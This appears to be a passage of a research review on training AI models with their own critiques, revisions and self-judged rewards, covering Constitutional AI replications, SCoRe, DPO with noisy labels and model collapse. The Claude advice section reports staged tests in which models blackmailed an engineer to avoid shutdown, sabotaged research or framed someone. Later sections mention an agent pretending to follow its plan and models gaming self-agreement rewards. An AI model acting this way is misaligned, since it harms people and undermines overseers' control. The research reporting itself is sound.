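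In a control run, the researchers kept the solutions fixed while the model learned to criticise them, and accuracy rose and then fell. Staleness could explain the decline, but the model's lack of practice at writing new solutions could explain it just as well.

The method relies on more than the model's own critiques. The model first learned from about 60,000 examples with critiques written by the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which had seen the correct solutions. Every later reward depended on known answers.

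### A refreshed copy against a frozen outsider

If outside critics become outdated, a current copy of the model could be a better critic even though it shares the model's weaknesses. *AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about sound recordings. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight chains of reasoning for each question, and a copy of the model compared them in pairs. Each chain earned one reward for reaching the right answer and another for the share of comparisons it won. The current model replaced the copy at regular intervals.

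The table gives accuracy on MMAU, a test of 1,000 questions about speech, music and other sounds, from one training run for each arrangement.

| Judge during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, reward for right answers only | 74.6% |
| Outside model, never updated | 75.1% |
| Copy of the model, replaced every 50 steps | 74.6% |
| Copy of the model, replaced every 100 steps | 75.6% |
| Copy of the model, replaced every 200 steps | 76.1% |
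| Copy of the model, replaced every 500 steps | 76.0% |
| Copy of the model, replaced every 1,000 steps | 75.1% |

The refreshed copy beat the frozen outside judge by one point, or about ten questions. With one run each, that could easily be chance, and the researchers found the best refresh interval using this same test. The pattern across intervals does make sense, because a judge that changes too often gives the model a moving target and one that changes too seldom lags behind. The refreshed copy also beat training without a judge on three other benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.1 points, but the researchers didn't try the frozen judge on those.

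The outside judge came from the same base model as the model it judged and had trained on the same questions, so it probably shared many of the same blind spots. A frozen judge from a different model family might have done better or worse.

The copy could also check reasoning against the recording. In one case it rejected reasoning that cited a sound the recording didn't contain, and three human annotators agreed. Fan and colleagues expect the method to work less well where a judge can't check an argument's premises. The judge only compared answers and the model never revised any, so the experiment is more relevant to who should judge answers than to who should write critiques.

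### Tests and proof checkers

The verdict of a program that runs code or checks a formal proof doesn't depend on how confident or fluent the answer is. The program doesn't become outdated as the model improves, and the model can't raise its score through style. Its report may not be much of a critique, however, because a failed test doesn't always show what is wrong. In the *CRITICEVAL* experiments, models given human-checked feedback repaired 32.2% of programs on the task that also supplied the results of running the code and 29.5% on the task that didn't. A program can also pass every test and fail on an input nobody tried, and a proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement but not that the statement means what its author intended. In training, these checks may be most useful for constraining a model's own judgement. The audio experiment, which Amazon researchers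 helped to run in 2026, kept a fixed check of the final answer in the reward throughout. The current model also replaced the old judge only if its accuracy on a batch of training questions was at least as high. Bao and colleagues used known answers in a similar way. Both of these successes for self-judgement therefore had a check that the model couldn't influence, which isn't available for essays or advice.

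## What training on self-revisions does to a model

Anthropic's researchers trained Claude on advice that it had drafted and then rewritten itself, a kind of text that has no answer key. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained with and without the rewriting step, a comparison missing from the 2022 Constitutional AI experiment.

### Claude rewriting its own advice

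The researchers wanted to correct a fault seen in staged tests, where Claude models of 2025 sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Their main measure was how often a model took the harmful option, averaged over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4's average was 22%.

The researchers first trained the model on good behaviour in similar scenarios. Claude generated the scenarios, and a judge model kept only the transcripts in which the assistant had not taken the harmful option. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts lowered the rate of harmful choices only to 15%. Filtering with Anthropic's preference model worked even less well, and the researchers suspect that it evaluated such situations poorly.

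The most efficient data came from a different setting, in which a user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice. The researchers produced it in six steps:

1. They split Claude's constitution into sections.
2. Claude invented situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Claude drafted the user's message.
4. Claude reviewed that message and rewrote it, for example to make it sound more like a real person.
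5. Claude answered the message, with an extra instruction to follow the constitution.
6. A new copy of Claude read the message and answer alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to follow it more closely.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid complains that staff must approve any automatic defence that affects more than 10% of the network, but attackers move faster than the approvals. The architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. In the final answer, Claude declines to name a number because the people who run the grid should decide. It suggests automating small, reversible defences and keeping human approval for anything that could cut off power.

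The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option after training on each kind of data.

| Further training data | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Staged dilemmas, filtered for good behaviour | 15% |
| Staged dilemmas, answered under extra ethical instructions and then filtered | about 3% |
| Advice, without step 6 (rewriting the answer) | 19% |
| Advice, without step 4 (rewriting the user's message) | 2% |
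| Advice, all six steps | about 1% |

Nearly all of the benefit of the advice data came from rewriting the answers. Training on the drafts lowered the rate by 3 points, while training on the rewrites lowered it by about 21. Leaving out step 4 made no clear difference, since the gap between 1% and 2% was within the margin of error.

As in the REFLECT experiments, the drafts came from a model already instructed to follow the constitution, so the rewrite did more than supply a missing instruction. But step 6 changed several things at once. The new copy of Claude was given a particular section of the constitution, had a finished answer to work from, and had no reason to defend that answer as its own. The researchers didn't have a new copy answer from scratch with the same section, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the section rather than from revising.

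The experiment also didn't include a separate critique step. Claude reviewed and rewrote the answer in one step, so the results support training on revisions but don't show whether a written critique would add anything.

On the staged dilemmas, the researchers got most of the improvement without revision. They added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and oppose deception, then removed them before training. In the sample answers, Claude refused to cheat with or without the instructions, but with them it explained its ethical reasons at greater length. It's unclear why instructions alone worked so well on the dilemmas and so poorly on the advice drafts. The dilemmas closely resembled the tests, so the model may have needed to generalise less.

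About 3 million tokens of advice data matched the effect of 85 million tokens of staged dilemmas, and the model trained on the advice data did better on a broader automated test for misaligned behaviour. This partly reduces the concern that the result depends on three staged scenarios.

The other limits are harder to dismiss. The experiments used one family of models at one company, and the comparison of pipeline steps measured harmful choices, not helpfulness. Kutasov and colleagues also expect that newer models could combine steps 5 and 6 by writing the better answer first. If so, the gain from revision was partly due to Claude Sonnet 4's limitations.

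Developers usually follow this kind of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which could undo its effects. To test this, the researchers trained a smaller, Haiku-class model on documents about the constitution and then on high-quality example answers. The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. Claude had rewritten the documents too, but the researchers didn't compare them with unrevised versions, so this experiment is evidence that the improvements last, not that the rewriting caused them.

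### What a small model learned from its revisions

Zhang's replication of Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B had more mixed results. Zhang first taught the pretrained model to follow instructions, then trained it on about 10,000 of its own revisions and about 5,000 preference pairs. On a set of harmful requests, the share of successful attacks fell from 71% to 42%. On MT-Bench, a test of ordinary two-turn conversation, the average score fell by 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46.

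Most of that loss came in the second turn, where the score fell from 5.3 to 4.3. The first-turn score fell only from 6.8 to 6.6. The model's habit of repeating its closing sentences may have contributed, because the repeated sentences would still be in the conversation when the second question arrived, but Zhang didn't test this.

These figures are for the model after both stages of training. GPT-4o, a stronger model, chose the better answer in each preference pair. The results therefore don't show how much of the safety gain came from the revisions, or how much of the loss in helpfulness came from GPT-4o's choices, such as its preference for a flat refusal over a lecture about bank robbery.

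Zhang describes the repeated closings as model collapse. The term usually refers to a gradual loss of quality or variety in models trained on model-written text, often over several generations. Here, a single round of training on revisions with repeated emojis caused the repeated closings.

Zhang concludes that small models may struggle to improve themselves and that large ones don't have this problem, but testing one size can't establish that. Removing the emojis before training, which Zhang recommends but didn't try, might have prevented the fault in the small model too.

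### Checking revisions before training on them

A simple filter could have caught the emojis. A revision that looks fine but doesn't fix the problem is harder to catch. In *UniEvo-VL*, Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to screen out such revisions while training the image generator Qwen-Image-2512.

For example, if the request is for a picture of two red cups and the generator draws three, a separate critic model identifies the mistake, and another model rewrites the request to stress that there should be exactly two. The critic stays fixed throughout, so this is not pure self-critique, although the generator uses a model from the same Qwen-VL family to process its requests.

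An image generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The researchers ran two copies of the generator, one with the original request and one with the rewritten request, and trained the first to match the second's prediction at the noisiest steps. They used this prediction as the training target instead of the corrected picture. The generator thus learned to respond to the original request as it would to the rewritten one.

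In the version with checking, the generator also drew a new picture from the rewritten request, and the critic compared it with the original request. The example went into training only if the critic accepted the new picture.

The table shows results for that version. GenEval and GenEval2 test whether pictures contain the right objects, colours and positions. The third test compares the writing in a picture with the requested text. Higher scores are better.

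| Test | Original model | Original model plus revision | Trained model | Trained model plus revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval (0 to 1) | 0.748 | 0.826 | 0.818 | 0.848 |
| GenEval2 (0 to 100) | 31.9 | 42.5 | 35.1 | 46.2 |
| Text in pictures (0 to 1) | 0.769 | 0.783 | 0.790 | 0.803 |

On GenEval, training captured almost 90% of the gain from critiquing and revising each picture, and the trained model took 4 seconds per picture instead of 51. On the harder GenEval2, it captured only about 30%. The trained models still gained from revision, so they had not learned everything they could from critiques.

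Without the checking step, the gains were unsteady. When Gemini rated the pictures at intervals during training, the GenEval scores rose every time, but the GenEval2 scores rose, dipped and rose again, and all five later ratings of text were slightly below the starting one. Wu and colleagues attribute this to rewritten requests that didn't fix the original error. The checking step removes those requests.

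In one run, collecting and checking examples took 154 GPU-hours, while training on them took 8. It's unclear how much the checking helped, because the main runs with and without it also differed in other settings. In the one matched comparison, on a newer generator called Qwen-Image-2.1, unchecked revisions were nearly as useful as checked ones. The model's GenEval2 score rose from about 13 to 39.4 with checking and to 37.9 without. Three runs with checking differed from one another by about as much as that final gap, and the version without checking was ahead at two of the earlier measurements.

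A second control measured how much the critique contributed. The researchers had a model improve each request without seeing a picture, then trained the generator the same way. The GenEval2 score rose from 13.5 to 32.4, compared with a rise from 13.3 to 39.4 with critiques of real pictures. So about 73% of the gain didn't require finding a mistake. This is one run, but the split resembles the earlier result with an untrained critic on writing tasks.

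Training also seemed to damage some good outputs. Scores rose greatly for requests that started low and fell by 1 to 4 points out of 100 for those that started high. Part of this pattern would appear without training, because low scores are partly bad luck and high scores are partly good luck. But the method also skips any picture that the critic accepts at first, so the generator gets no training on what it already does well.

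As with the emojis, the trained model picked up an unintended habit. Some pictures had muted colours and plain, pale backgrounds, which the researchers trace to feedback prompts that favoured realism. They warn that such small biases could build up over repeated training.

When the researchers trained the model to imitate the accepted pictures directly, as Constitutional AI does with text, the share of requirements met fell from 80.7% to 72.5% after 50 updates. With a higher learning rate, it fell from 80.4% to 66.4% after 20 updates. Matching predictions instead raised it from 80.5% to 82.5% after 50 updates. These tests show that a model can get worse by training on revisions that a critic has checked and approved. They don't establish that imitation is always worse for images, because they used 100 requests and the settings differed between methods.

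### Rewarding a better second answer

A developer may want the model to learn to correct itself, as well as to write better first answers. Imitation has a poor record at teaching self-correction too. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, the 2024 Google DeepMind paper that introduced the SCoRe method, gives two reasons why fine-tuning on examples of correction mainly taught models to leave right answers alone.

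The examples contain mistakes from an earlier model, and the trained model makes different ones, so it gets little practice correcting its own errors. Training can also teach the model one narrow way of revising, such as making tiny edits, that helps little on new problems. The later multiplication and Sudoku experiments with planted errors fit the first explanation.

Reinforcement learning solves the mismatch because the model practises on answers it has just written. But if training simply rewards a correct second answer, the model can earn the reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it, so it may improve at solving problems without learning to correct anything. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, calls this a collapse in behaviour and explains that SCoRe addresses it by training in two stages, so that training for high scores doesn't overwrite the correction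 strategy.

SCoRe's first stage rewards the second answer while keeping first answers close to what the model would have written before training, so the easiest way to score better is to revise better. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus when a revision improves on the draft. Gemini models trained this way gave better second answers than first ones on mathematics and code. The reward relied on known answers and tests, so a developer would need those during training, but not afterwards.

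*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with Qwen3-4B. Before training, the model's revisions raised its accuracy only from 59.6% to 60.7% and corrected 2.7% of its wrong answers. These figures imply that the revisions made almost no right answers wrong, so they rarely changed whether an answer was right. The training combined two objectives, one in which the model revised or rephrased an answer after learning whether it was right, and another in which it evaluated and corrected its work while writing. According to the paper, the model needed both objectives to improve its first answers and its revisions together.

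### Rewarding the model's own judgement

SCoRe's rewards come from outside the model. A developer can also let the model's criticism of its own work affect the reward. *StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents that complete multi-step tasks, such as shopping on WebShop or doing chores in ALFWorld, a text-based household game.

The agent first wrote a short plan, then acted on it. Afterwards, the same model reviewed its actions and flagged any step that neither followed the plan nor helped with the task. Each flagged step reduced the reward by 0.1 points, while completing the task earned up to 1 point from the simulation. The model received no reward for its judgements, so it had no direct incentive to flag fewer steps.

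The researchers tested the judgements by comparing them with those of GPT-5.5, a stronger model, on 200 attempts at two points in training. Agreement rose from 72.6% of steps at the start to 90.1% after 50 training steps.

Part of that rise could come from the agent making fewer mistakes, since a judge that approves nearly everything will often be right about a good agent. But the study's other figures imply that the agent's self-judgement also improved. GPT-5.5 found fault with about 62% of the steps at the start and 31% later. Over the same period, the share of faulty steps that the agent also flagged rose from 74% to 89%, and the share of good steps that it wrongly flagged fell from about 30% to 9%. The agent therefore improved on both measures, at least by GPT-5.5's standard.

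The penalty helped, but only at a low weight. In a smaller test with a 3-billion-parameter model, adding self-judgement alone raised success on WebShop from 64.0% to 66.7%. The gain on ALFWorld was similar, but results there varied too much between runs to be sure of it. In the full method, making the penalty ten times larger cut WebShop success from 73.4% to 61.8%. GPT-5.5 also checked whether the agent only pretended to follow its plan, and flagged 1.5% to 3% of attempts as suspicious but none as clearly deceptive.

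Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, gave the model's own standards a larger role. Their model solved mathematics problems and also wrote rubrics, which were short criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding irrelevant detours. A separate model, which stayed fixed during training, checked whether each solution met each rubric.

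A rubric affected the reward only if solutions that met it were more often correct. Suppose the model writes four solutions to a problem and two are right. A rubric that only the two right solutions meet is useful. The researchers discarded rubrics met by one right and one wrong solution, which are uncorrelated with correctness, and rubrics met by all four, which don't distinguish between solutions.

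In a first experiment, solutions were rewarded only for meeting the remaining rubrics, not for reaching the right answer. Accuracy on two sets of competition problems still rose steadily. When random numbers replaced the rubric scores, accuracy didn't improve and at one point dropped sharply, so the rubric scores carried real information.

However, the known answers still determined which rubrics counted. The model earned reward for reasoning like that found in right answers, though not for right answers themselves. Before this, it had trained on examples from a stronger model. It was therefore far from improving on its own judgement alone, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether the method would work where nobody can verify the answer.

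Combining rubrics with a reward for right answers gave modest gains over rewarding answers alone. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 34.8% to 37.5% on the AIME 2024 problems and from 32.5% to 33.3% on the 2025 problems, but fell by 1.8 points on medical questions. Gains were smaller for the 4-billion-parameter model.

The researchers also rewarded the model for writing a high share of useful rubrics. Without that reward, its solutions met more and more of its rubrics, but meeting them didn't become a better sign that a solution was correct. With the reward, meeting them did become a better sign, and the rubrics became harder to satisfy. Fixed rubrics would probably have become outdated, as the critics did.

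### Scores that rise and then collapse

Too much training can make a model worse even when the reward is accurate. Lin trained Qwen2.5-7B to write programs for competition problems, rewarding it only when the code was correct. In one run, the share of problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 training steps, then fell close to zero by step 200.

Lin proposes that early training strengthens skills the model already has, and that later training narrows its answers to a few brittle patterns that used to earn rewards. The dataset and reward stayed the same, so the collapse didn't come from forgetting an old task while learning a new one. Limiting how far the model's parameters could move didn't prevent it.

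Lin saw the same rise and fall in repeated runs with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, each trained in ten consecutive blocks of 20 steps. The table gives the average share of problems the 7-billion-parameter model solved after the last block.

| Method | Problems solved | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic reinforcement learning | 11.8% | not given here |
| Stopping each block near its peak and continuing from the best version | 22.2% | 3 |
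| Scoring each program relative to others for the same problem | 20.7% | 5 |
| Both changes together | 17.0% | 3 |

Either change alone nearly doubled the final score, but neither removed the problem. With relative scoring, the model still lost about 17 points between the peak and the end of a typical block, as much as with the basic method. The combined method did worse than either change alone because one of its three runs collapsed in the last block. All the averages are below the 25% at which the single long run started, though the two kinds of run may not be directly comparable.

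This experiment involved no self-critique or self-revision, so it shows a danger of the reinforcement learning itself. A self-judged reward adds another danger, because the model can raise its score by becoming easier to satisfy. Lin cites 2025 work by Kumar and colleagues in which models trained for long periods to agree with their own answers eventually reached perfect agreement by ignoring the question and giving the same stock reply every time.

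Lin also cites evidence that repeated rounds of fine-tuning on a model's own output raised accuracy on the target task but made the answers less varied and worsened performance on unfamiliar problems. A developer who tracks only the score used in training would miss both effects.

### Model collapse without any revision

In the simplest form of self-training, a model writes text, trains on it and repeats, with no critique, revision or reward. Model collapse is easiest to understand in this setting. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 texts a model writes. A sample of 500 texts has about a 61% chance of not including that fact, and a new model trained only on that sample would have no example to learn it from. The model's errors also enter the training data as if they were facts.

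Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested this on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens of text, either without a prompt or by continuing short passages from its original training data, and then continued its pretraining on that text. The table gives the average score on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

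| Model | How the text began | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | From nothing | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7B | From 64 tokens of real text | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13B | From nothing | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13B | From 64 tokens of real text | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

The scores never rose, but they fell slowly, by at most about two points over three rounds in any setting. The larger model did no better than the smaller one. These models had already trained on real text and kept most of what they had learned, unlike the imaginary model above, which learned from generated text alone.

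The 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose when its training continued on real text instead, so the self-written text, rather than the training procedure, probably caused the fall in scores. The evidence was weaker for the 13-billion-parameter model, whose average stayed at 65.3 with real text. GPT-4o preferred real text to the models' own in most comparisons, by a margin that grew each round. The researchers found no consistent link between the variety of the generated text and the fall in scores, which suggests that the text's quality was the bigger problem in this experiment.

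They also tried filtering the 7-billion-parameter model's text by how predictable it was to the model. In the one round they tested, the average stayed at its pre-training level of 59.9 when they kept the moderately predictable texts, and fell to 59.5 without filtering. Predictability is a crude measure of quality, since a model's own mistakes can be perfectly predictable to it.

*Refining Large Language Models with Self-Generated Data Through Iterative Training* describes a more ambitious filter, in which the model learns to judge its own output while learning to write. The paper reports that Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models improved at following instructions and judging quality.

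Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on pipelines designed by people, which bring in knowledge from outside the model. They base this on their interpretation of other studies and did not test such a pipeline themselves. The advice experiment partly fits this conclusion. Claude wrote the training examples, but people wrote the constitution, chose the kind of dilemma and designed the rewriting step. They also had a test that gave clearly different results, 19% and 1%, and without it they couldn't have known that the drafts were nearly useless as training data.

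## Why imperfect revisions can still teach a model

Models often revise badly, yet training on their revisions can work, as the Claude advice data showed. Training fits one model to thousands of examples, so a mistake in one of them may matter little. Four mechanisms help explain how a model can learn from flawed revisions, but all of them fail when the revisions share the same flaw.

### Leaving out the instructions

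Constitutional AI trains on the prompt and the revision, without the principle, draft and critique that the model had in context when it wrote the revision. This is a form of context distillation, which *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines as using the same model as teacher and student. The teacher gets an extra prompt, and the student learns to give the teacher's answers without it.

Suppose a model answers the question about a neighbour's wifi safely 10% of the time on its own, and 80% of the time after a principle and a critique. Imitation training raises the probability of the answers in the data, and the best possible fit reproduces their proportions. After successful training, the model therefore answers safely about 80% of the time with no instruction. In general, for a prompt x, an answer y and a hidden context c,

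new probability of y given x = average over c of (old probability of y given x and c)

The critique affects training only through the revision, so a mistaken critique does no harm if the revision is good.

The averaging also dilutes odd instructions while preserving what most of the principles have in common. In the theft example, a principle about young children led the model to remove the statement that theft is illegal. If only one of the 16 principles has that effect, the trained model should leave the statement out about one time in 16.

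Training has to hide the extra text for this to work. *P^2O* (2026), which trains models with helpful templates on hard problems, warns that a model can stay dependent on a template if training keeps it in view. The plain prompt must also show when the behaviour applies. If only the hidden context mentions that the user is a child, the student has to guess, so it will sometimes address adults as children.

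Other features of the hidden context carry over. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) trained models on mathematics with worked solutions in the teacher's context. When the context kept the model's own thinking, the model's reasoning grew longer during training and accuracy was highest, while without that thinking the reasoning shrank towards zero length.

The student may learn the behaviour better if it doesn't just copy the teacher's finished answers. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student wrote its own answers and learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to them. This worked better than copying on mathematics, text games, and tasks outside the training data.

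### Mistakes that scatter

A model that reproduces the proportions in its training data also reproduces the mistakes. Suppose 70% of the revisions for some kind of prompt are right and the other 30% are split evenly among six different mistakes. The right answer is then 14 times as likely as any single mistake, so a model that learned these proportions would be right every time if it always gave its most probable answer. But chat models usually sample answers according to their probabilities, so it would be wrong 30% of the time.

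Developers can reduce such errors by lowering the temperature, which makes the model favour its more probable outputs. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises the right answer's probability from 70% to 97%. If all the wrong revisions made the same mistake, it would rise to only 84%. Real models apply the temperature word by word, so long answers won't follow these figures exactly.

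Image classifiers can learn from mostly wrong labels when the errors are scattered. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled picture of a handwritten digit. Because some random labels were right by chance, an average of 11 in every 101 labels gave the correct digit, and 10 gave each wrong digit. The best network still classified 91% of new pictures correctly. The researchers suggest that random labels push the network in different directions and roughly cancel out, while the correct ones push it the same way.

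The network still needs more data when labels are noisier. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others. Accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one. Accuracy therefore depends more on how often the most common mistake occurs than on the total number of mistakes.

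Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, studied label errors that are spread evenly among the wrong labels. They proved that with K possible labels and unlimited data, suitable networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K - 1)/K. This limit is 90% for ten labels and 50% for two.

A trained model can even become more accurate than its training labels. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, studied a classifier that learns from another classifier's guesses, with a penalty for treating near-identical inputs differently. They proved that

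new error ≤ 2/(c - 1) × old error + 2c/(c - 1) × μ

Here c measures how well connected each class is. Any small group of examples must have a neighbourhood at least c times its size. μ bounds the share of examples that lie too close to another class. If the old error is 10%, c is 9 and μ is negligible, the new error is at most 2.5%. The theorem requires c above 3 and an old error below one third in every class.

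The wrong guesses disappear because similar examples are labelled correctly. Suppose a developer has revised responses to ten differently worded requests for shoplifting tips, and one revision leaves the tips in. A model that treats the ten requests alike will learn to refuse them all. But if the reviser misses the harm whenever a request is framed as a story, the examples most similar to each failure are failures too. This is only an analogy, since the theorem covers classifiers and ordinary fine-tuning does not penalise inconsistency.

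### Learning from the difference

A preference pair can teach a model something even if both answers are poor. The formula for DPO's loss shows why:

z = β × [log(π(better)/π_ref(better)) - log(π(worse)/π_ref(worse))]

loss = -log(1/(1 + e^(-z)))

π is the probability the model gives an answer, π_ref is the probability the frozen starting model gives it, and β controls how closely the trained model stays to the frozen one. At the start, z is 0. The loss falls as z rises, and nothing in it measures how good either answer is.

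Now suppose that 30% of the labels are backwards at random. Across many similar pairs, the average loss is

0.7 × loss(z) + 0.3 × loss(-z)

The expected loss is lowest when 1/(1 + e^(-z)) equals 0.7, which gives z = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Because z is positive, the model still learns to prefer the better kind of answer. With perfect labels, the loss would keep falling as z grew, so the wrong labels limit the strength of the preference without changing its direction.

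At a flip rate of 50%, z is 0 and the model learns nothing. Above 50%, it learns the wrong preference. In the earlier Llama-3.1-70B run, revision repaired 122 answers and damaged 159, so marking every revision as better would give z = ln(122/159), or about -0.26.

Randomly flipping labels does lower quality in practice. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 comparisons with some labels flipped. Against a model trained on the original labels, it won 45.9% of the time with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped, where 50% would mean equal quality.

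Preference pairs that a model makes for itself can be too noisy to help. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models on logic puzzles using pairs built without known answers. The smallest model's accuracy rose only from 7.8% to 8.4%, while the 4-billion-parameter model's rose by 31% relative to its starting value. The paper estimates that a model needs to solve about 30% of these puzzles before its judgements carry more signal than noise.

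In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn from two answers that are both worse than its own. In one experiment, they took Llama-3.2-3B, which normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer, and trained it on answers with only two or three.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with 3 | 4.4 |
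| Preferring 3 over 2 | 81.1 |
| Preferring 2 over 3 | 1.1 |
| Preferring 3 over 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation moved the model towards the examples. Preference pairs taught it to use more headings, and it went far beyond the examples, making almost every word a heading. A preference pair therefore doesn't show the model how far to go.

The researchers then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, on pairs of answers from small models, always marking the larger model's answer as better. The table gives average scores on 11 standard tests.

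| Pairs used for training | Score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | - | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs, from much stronger models | - | 63.0 |

Training on the cheap pairs worked as well as training on the original ones, which used answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 of labelling by GPT-4o. Answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model helped even though it scored 11 points below the model being trained. Training the model to imitate answers improved it only when they came from a stronger model.

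Scores rose with the gap in quality between the two answers, up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. The quality of the preferred answer also mattered, but much less once it reached the trained model's own level. This partly reconciles the result with the earlier finding that the preferred answer matters most in DPO. However, preferring a 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of the 14- or 32-billion-parameter versions made the trained model worse, perhaps because training also pushed down the rejected answers, which were better than the trained model's own.

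Self-revision supplies preferred answers at about the model's own level, but they are often only slightly better than the rejected ones. In the test closest to this setup, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it to imitate its own answers lowered the score to 62.7.

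They also proved a simple version of the result for linear classifiers. Training moves the student in the direction

(stronger teacher's parameters) - (weaker teacher's parameters)

Subtracting one teacher from the other cancels the errors they share. The remaining errors are usually unrelated to the student's, so the useful part of the difference outweighs them. For example, if the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student once the problem has more than 2,000 dimensions.

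The proof fits self-revision less well, because the student writes both the draft and the revision. A mistake they share cancels out, so the pair neither corrects nor directly strengthens it. The danger is that the revision adds a mistake the student already tends to make, which training then amplifies.

### Making rare good answers common

A model may generate a good answer only occasionally but rate it above its other answers when it does. Training can then move the model towards the answers it rates most highly, which Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. (This is not the Huang group that tested self-correction.) In one version, the model scores several of its own answers to each prompt, keeps the best one (best-of-N), and is then trained to imitate the answers it kept.

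Suppose the best answer has a 5% chance of appearing in each attempt. The chance that it appears at least once in 50 attempts is 1 - 0.95^50, or about 92%. If the model always recognises it, training could turn a 5% answer into a 92% one, with no need to draw 50 answers later. If the best answer has only a 0.1% chance, 50 attempts will find it about 5% of the time, and there is little to train on. Huang, Block and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows with the average of

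1 / (probability of the top-rated answer)

Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can avoid this dependence in some settings.

The researchers scored each answer by the probability the model itself assigned to it. Training on the highest-scoring of 50 answers raised Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy by 19% of its starting value on competition mathematics, 12% on a logic test and 2% on grade-school problems. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose promising combinations of model and task and reported the best version saved during training.

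Probability is also a poor guide to quality when answers differ in length. Twenty words at 90% each have a combined probability of 12%, while 100 words at 95% each have 0.6%. A hasty answer can therefore rank above a careful one. GPT-3.5 did worse on grade-school problems as the number of attempts grew, because choosing the most probable answer favored short ones. Models almost always had at least one correct answer among 50 attempts, so the main difficulty was identifying it.

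Sharpening adds no knowledge, since the model trains only on text it could already write. Strozzi (2026) tested this in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* by training Qwen3-4B on its own programs that passed an exact check. The tasks called for small programs that transform text. With 8 attempts per task, the trained model solved more tasks than the original, but with 64 attempts the original solved more in all four training runs.

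Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model much more likely to solve the easier one but even less likely to solve the hard one.

| | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | Average solved in 8 attempts | Average solved in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 36% | 86% |
| After training | 60% | 0.2% | 51% | 56% |

The trained model is better for a user who asks once, but it has lost some of its range. Strozzi contrasts this with ProRL, a method in which much longer reinforcement learning reportedly let a model solve problems its starting version never solved. ProRL encouraged exploration and ran for thousands of steps, while Strozzi's test used a few rounds of imitation.

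### When the mistakes agree

All of these mechanisms work only if the mistakes differ from one example to the next. A systematic mistake recurs across examples, so the model learns it as if it were correct. More data makes this worse, because the model sees the same mistake more often.

If a model dates the opening of the Eiffel Tower to 1899 instead of 1889 in 70% of its revisions, imitation makes 1899 its most likely answer. A preference pair doesn't correct the error if the draft and the revision both say 1899. Sharpening favours 1899 because the model already gives it a high probability. Hidden instructions don't help either, since a principle about honesty doesn't supply the right date.

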